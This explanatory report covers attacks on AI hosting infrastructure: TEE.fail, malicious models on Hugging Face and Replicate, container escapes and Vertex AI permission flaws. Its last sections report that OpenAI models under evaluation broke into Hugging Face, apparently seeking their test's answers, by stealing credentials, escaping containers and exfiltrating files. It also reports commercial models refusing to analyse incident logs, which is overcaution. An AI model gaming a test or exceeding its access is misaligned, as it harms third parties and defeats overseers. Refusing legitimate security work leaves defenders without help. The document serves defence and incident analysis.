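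Intel and AMD offer this for processors, and NVIDIA offers it for GPUs. NVIDIA's version reserves whole GPUs for one customer, so it also prevents the attack demonstrated in GPUHammer, in which one customer damages another's model.

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on this protection that requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area in which the customer's program runs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, describe a device that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. They built it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

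The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer cannot read the data but can recognise it when it appears again. To sign a report, Intel's software processes a secret one-time number a few bits at a time and looks up each group in a table. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries. The researchers recorded how each entry looked when encrypted, then watched which one the software read at each step. Every match revealed another group of bits. The complete number and the signature are enough to calculate the signing key.

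With that key, an attacker can sign a false report on any computer. Chuang and colleagues ran AI workloads without protection while passing both Intel's and NVIDIA's checks. They could present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to break into a protected GPU.

### Is physical access a fair exception?

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain outside the threats its technology is meant to stop. AMD says the same of its own technology in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and rules out a fix. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

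The makers' position is consistent, because they had already said that their server products do not fully protect against physical attacks and rely on the data centre for that protection. This position is reasonable for customers of a large cloud company, where an attacker would have to install the device in a guarded building. But many customers use confidential computing because they do not trust the operator, who owns the machine and can open it at any time. For them, Schneier is right, and excluding physical attacks removes much of the protection they wanted.

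A proper repair would need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Its older technology for personal computers encrypted the same data differently each time, but protected only up to 512 MB of memory, far too little for a large language model. The server version protects up to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has discontinued the older version, partly because of its performance. The paper considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware solution.

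Some services have therefore started to check where a processor is. They release secrets only to machines in a recognised cloud, or to individual processors on an approved list. This keeps data away from a stranger's modified server, but the customer again has to trust the cloud company to control who can open its machines.

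## 2024 onward: cloud platforms shared by many customers

A cloud customer also has to trust the software that separates its work from other customers' work. An attacker usually needs only an account to target that software. The provider runs other customers' models and datasets, which can contain code, on the same equipment. Containers share a kernel, so a flaw in the kernel, or in a privileged program that sets up containers, can remove the barrier between customers. Each job also runs under an identity, which is an account for programs instead of people, and malicious code inside the job can use all of that identity's permissions.

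Cloud hosting has security advantages too. Large providers employ specialists whom most of their customers could not afford, and they sometimes learn of a flaw before the public does. They can also fix it for all their customers at once, whereas the owner of each exposed Ollama server had to install the fix separately. But one mistake by a provider can expose all its customers, who normally cannot inspect its internal network for such mistakes.

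### Uploaded models that reach other customers

Hugging Face runs many of the models on its site so that visitors can try them. Researchers at Wiz tested what a malicious model could do there and published their findings in April 2024, according to The Hacker News' *AI-as-a-Service Providers* (2024). They took GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, changed its pickle file so that loading the file ran their code, and uploaded it as a private model. Hugging Face still ran pickle files that its scanner had labelled dangerous, because many users depended on the format. The altered model answered ordinary questions normally but ran commands when given a chosen keyword.

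The code ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud. Each machine, or node, in such a cluster can get its credentials from a metadata service at an internal address. The container could also reach that address, so Wiz obtained the node's identity and used it to list other containers and read secrets. Wiz says this could have led to access to other customers' private models, but it does not describe opening any. It recommended a setting that limits how far the metadata service's replies can travel, so that they reach the node but not its containers.

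Wiz also tested Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts. Running Spaces were well isolated, but code that ran while a Space was being built could reach an internal registry where Hugging Face stored many customers' finished applications. Wiz could have downloaded or overwritten any of them, so an attacker could have replaced a popular application with a malicious copy. Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal registries and worked with Hugging Face on the fixes.

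Replicate, another hosting service, accepts models packaged in containers. Wiz uploaded a malicious container and found that it had few permissions in the cluster. But it shared a network with one of Replicate's own containers, which passed requests to the model. Replicate's container kept an unencrypted connection open to a central queue of requests and results from many customers. Wiz did not have the queue's password, but it could insert commands into the connection after Replicate's program had logged in.

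The researchers changed a waiting request so that its results went to a server they controlled. The server received the prompt and the model's answer, and they showed that it could alter the answer. They tested this only on a request from a second account of their own, but Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* concludes that the flaw exposed the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers. A company using a hosted model to screen payments, for example, could have received false answers even though nobody had changed its model or code.

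Replicate admits in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024) that it knew this traffic needed encryption but thought that isolating the containers gave it more time. It had missed that the two containers shared a network. On February 2, 2024, less than a day after consulting Wiz, Replicate removed from all model containers the network privileges that the attack required. It has encrypted the traffic since February 20, and it found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. The initial repair came just over two weeks after Wiz's first report, but it protected every customer without requiring them to do anything.

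### Escaping the container

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets a container use a GPU by making the necessary drivers and libraries available inside it as it starts. The toolkit does this with the host machine's privileges while handling files that the customer supplied, before many of the container's usual restrictions take effect. Wiz had set out to learn whether customers sharing a GPU could reach each other's data through the GPU itself, but put that question aside when it saw how much of the toolkit an attacker could reach.

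The flaw it found, CVE-2024-0132, was a badly timed check like the one in Diffusers. The toolkit looked up a list of library files in the container, confirmed that each path stayed inside the container, and then attached the files one at a time. An attacker could arrange the files so that attaching one changed where the next path led. The toolkit would then attach the host's entire file system to the container. This gave the attacker read-only access to the host's files, but the attacker could also contact the program that starts containers and have it start a new one with full control of the host.

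By October 3, 2024, NVIDIA had released a fix for versions up to 1.16.1, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024). NVIDIA's security team then discovered that the fix was incomplete. The remaining flaw became CVE-2025-23359, and version 1.17.4 fixed both flaws. Meanwhile, Wiz withheld the technical details so that NVIDIA and the cloud providers could finish their repairs. Wiz had found several vulnerable providers, and at some of them an attacker could use the flaw to take over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers.

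Replicate was one of the services where escaping a container led to further access. Ben Sasson (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, describes how Wiz escaped a container there, found a password on the host and again reached the central queue. Replicate's earlier repairs had protected the connection to the queue, but they could not protect the password from someone who controlled the host.

A second escape, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. While creating a container, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with full privileges. The helper inherited settings from the container, including one that can make a program load extra code. A malicious container could therefore make the helper run the attacker's code with control of the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* entry gives the flaw a score of 9.0. NVIDIA received the report in May 2025 and published its bulletin on July 15, with a fix in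 version 1.17.8. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could turn the helper off.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* points out that closing a machine to the internet does not protect it, because the attack arrives inside the container. These flaws are therefore most dangerous for services that run customers' containers. Wiz calls the second flaw a systemic risk to the AI industry because so many providers use the same toolkit. However, its evidence comes from its own tests, and neither of its accounts describes an attack by criminals.

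Wiz recommends treating containers as a weak barrier and adding at least one strong one, such as a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container reaches only that customer's work. Google's gVisor makes containers stricter by adding a layer between them and the kernel, but it did not stop CVE-2024-0132 from exposing the host's files. The final takeover, however, did not work unchanged on some systems. A virtual machine would not have fixed Replicate's original problem either, because the model's container was meant to run alongside another container that had access to every customer's requests.

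### Jobs with too many permissions

An attacker doesn't need to escape if the job's identity can already read what they want. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws, which became public in November 2024 (The Hacker News, 2024).

One flaw was in custom training jobs. Google ran each job under an identity that could, by default, read all the stored files and data tables in the customer's project, which is Google Cloud's grouping of a customer's resources. Anyone allowed to create a job could write one that read this data. For instance, a junior researcher with permission to run experiments might have been able to read the company's sales records.

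The other flaw let an attacker use one deployed model to copy the others in the same project. Unit 42 deployed a malicious model in its own test project and found that the identity the model ran under had read-only access. That was enough to download every other model deployed in the project. The downloads included adapters, the small sets of extra weights that a company produces by training a language model further on its own data. Google's website did not let users export those language models, but the identity could read the storage that held their adapters.

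This second attack crossed from one model to another within a single customer's project, so the attacker would first have to persuade someone at the company to deploy the malicious model. An obvious way would be to upload it to a public hub. Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 advises companies to let very few people deploy models in projects that hold sensitive ones, and to keep test and live systems separate.

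Unit 42 found broad permissions again in Vertex AI's service for hosting AI agents. *Double Agents* reports that a malicious agent could take the credentials of its default identity and use them to read every file in the customer's cloud storage. The same credentials also gave access to private repositories containing Google's own code. Google told Unit 42 that the identity could not alter the software that other customers used.

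Google responded by documenting more clearly which identities Vertex AI uses and recommending that customers replace the default identity with one that has only the permissions their agent needs. It also changed the process for deploying agents, though Unit 42 does not say whether new agents start with fewer permissions. The recommendation is sound, but it protects only customers who know about it. CERT/CC's objection to Google's handling of Keras applies here too, because a safer default would also protect customers who don't know about the recommendation.

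### How an outsider could replace a model

In March 2026, Unit 42 reported a flaw that attackers could exploit without access to the victim's project. Google's Python library for uploading models to Vertex AI first puts the model in a storage area called a bucket. If the user did not choose a bucket, the library generated a name from the project's identifier and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud and project identifiers are often public, so an attacker could predict the name and create the bucket first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the victim's model to the attacker's bucket.

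The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Vertex AI read it. In Unit 42's test, a program detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had swapped the file after 1.4 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the replacement ran the attacker's code, which could obtain credentials for reading the victim's other deployed models and listing the names of the victim's data tables. The attack worked only if the victim had not chosen a bucket and the default bucket did not yet exist in that region.

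The technique resembles the one behind torchtriton, where an attacker also registered a name the real owner had left unclaimed. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library. Google added a random part to the bucket's name on March 31 and an ownership check on April 15, in version 1.148.0. Unit 42 had seen no attacks, according to The Hacker News (2026).

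### Who has to fix what

Cloud providers commonly take responsibility for the platform and leave customers responsible for what they put on it. An incident on the cloud platform Modal in July 2026 fits this division. An intruder used a customer's service that let anyone on the internet run code without a login, the same mistake that the owners of open Ray clusters had made. Modal's technology chief, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the platform's own isolation had held.

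In other cases, responsibility is harder to divide between the provider and its customers. The flaw in Vertex AI's upload library was in Google's code, but that code ran on customers' computers, where Google could not update it.

| Weakness | What the provider did | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate's shared network | Removed privileges and encrypted traffic | Nothing |
| NVIDIA's Container Toolkit | Installed updates on the machines it managed | Update any machines they managed themselves |
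| Vertex AI's training jobs and deployed models | Fixed both flaws | Limit who can deploy models |
| Vertex AI's agents | Changed documentation and deployment | Supply an identity with fewer permissions |
| Vertex AI's upload library | Released a corrected version | Install it |
| Open service on Modal | Nothing | Require a login |

A customer can therefore use a well-run platform and still be exposed months after the provider finished its work. Customers who assume that the provider handles all security are most likely to miss the tasks in the last column. They are particularly likely to miss choosing a narrower identity, because a job with too many permissions still runs normally.

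### The breach of Hugging Face

The intruder who used the open service on Modal also broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the program that automatically processes uploaded datasets. The company first described both weaknesses as ways to run code but, as Elastic explains, distinguished between them in a later timeline.

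One weakness involved HDF5, a format for scientific data that lets a file refer to data stored in another file. The malicious dataset used this feature to refer to files on Hugging Face's processing machine, exposing their contents, including secrets and the program's source code. The other involved Jinja2, the language in which most chat templates are written. A template in the dataset's configuration ran code on the machine.

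From there, the intruder took control of a node, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. According to Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, the intruder got the node's credentials from the metadata service, started a privileged container to control the node, found one credential whose access was far too broad, and used a stolen key to join the company's private network. Wiz had also used the metadata service to get out of a container in its research two years earlier, though it had tested the service that runs models, not the one that processes datasets.

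Metz, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, reported on July 22 that the intruder turned out to be OpenAI models under evaluation. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a passage from Hugging Face's timeline in which the company says it believes the models were looking for the solutions to their test, on the chance that it hosted them.

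Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. Its full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions from July 9 to July 13. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 11,569 of them, about two-thirds, took place on the Saturday and Sunday. The total measures activity more than damage, since it includes work the intruder did on its outside base and presumably many failed attempts.

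The intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked that its published packages and container images were clean. On July 16, it was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, and it promised to contact any affected parties directly.

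Hugging Face closed both entry routes, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept and changed its alerts so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

Hugging Face wanted to use commercial AI models to analyse the logs for its investigation, but the models' safety filters rejected the attack commands in the logs. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the work in hours. It says this would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

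Akamai argues that every technique in the attack was old and would have surprised nobody in 2015. Hugging Face says that AI platforms are "uniquely exposed" through the systems that process their data. Akamai's view better fits how the intruder moved after getting in. Even the entry was not unique to AI, because services that build and test software have long had to run strangers' code. AI platforms face a special difficulty, however, because the code can arrive in something that users and engineers regard as data.

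### Controls that would have broken the chain

The best place to stop this attack was the machine that processed the dataset. A worker that handles strangers' files should hold no secrets, have no access to the metadata service and run in its own virtual machine, which the platform deletes after each job. The HDF5 weakness would then have revealed little of value, and the code run later in the attack would have had no useful access to other systems. These measures slow processing and use more computing power for every dataset, though almost all datasets are harmless. That seems reasonable for a company that accepts files from anyone.

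Rules limiting which containers a cluster can start are a second barrier. If the cluster had blocked a privileged container with access to the node's files, the intruder would have needed another way to take over the node. Hugging Face's stricter rules may prevent a repeat of this step, but they would not have protected the secrets on the worker.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observes that most of the damage after the intruder got in came through credentials. It recommends giving each credential few permissions and a short lifetime. Limiting permissions probably matters more against an intruder this fast, because a credential that opens only one dataset is of little use however quickly someone acts. The intruder carried out 7,677 actions on its busiest day, an average of about 320 an hour, so it could still have used a stolen credential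 that expired after an hour for hundreds of them. An intruder who still controls the worker may also be able to request a new credential when the old one expires.

A list of approved addresses for outgoing traffic would have blocked many of the public websites through which the intruder sent its instructions and stolen files. But the intruder also stored material in two public repositories on Hugging Face itself, and the list would have let that traffic through because Hugging Face's own machines need to contact the site. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a company that monitors such threats, reports that the company found 544 objects in those repositories, including stolen files, and retrieved 510 of them. Hugging Face would also have had to restrict which repositories each machine could write to.

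Faster alerts could have shortened the intrusion, though they would not have prevented the initial entry. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, with a language model helping to separate real warnings from routine ones. The promise to reach someone within minutes "any day of the week" suggests that warnings had previously waited, and the intruder did most of its work over a weekend. At the busiest day's rate, the intruder could have taken about 50 more actions if someone had responded within ten minutes, compared with more than 10,000 between Saturday morning and Monday. To respond that quickly, whoever receives the alert also needs the authority to cut off a cluster before the warning is confirmed.
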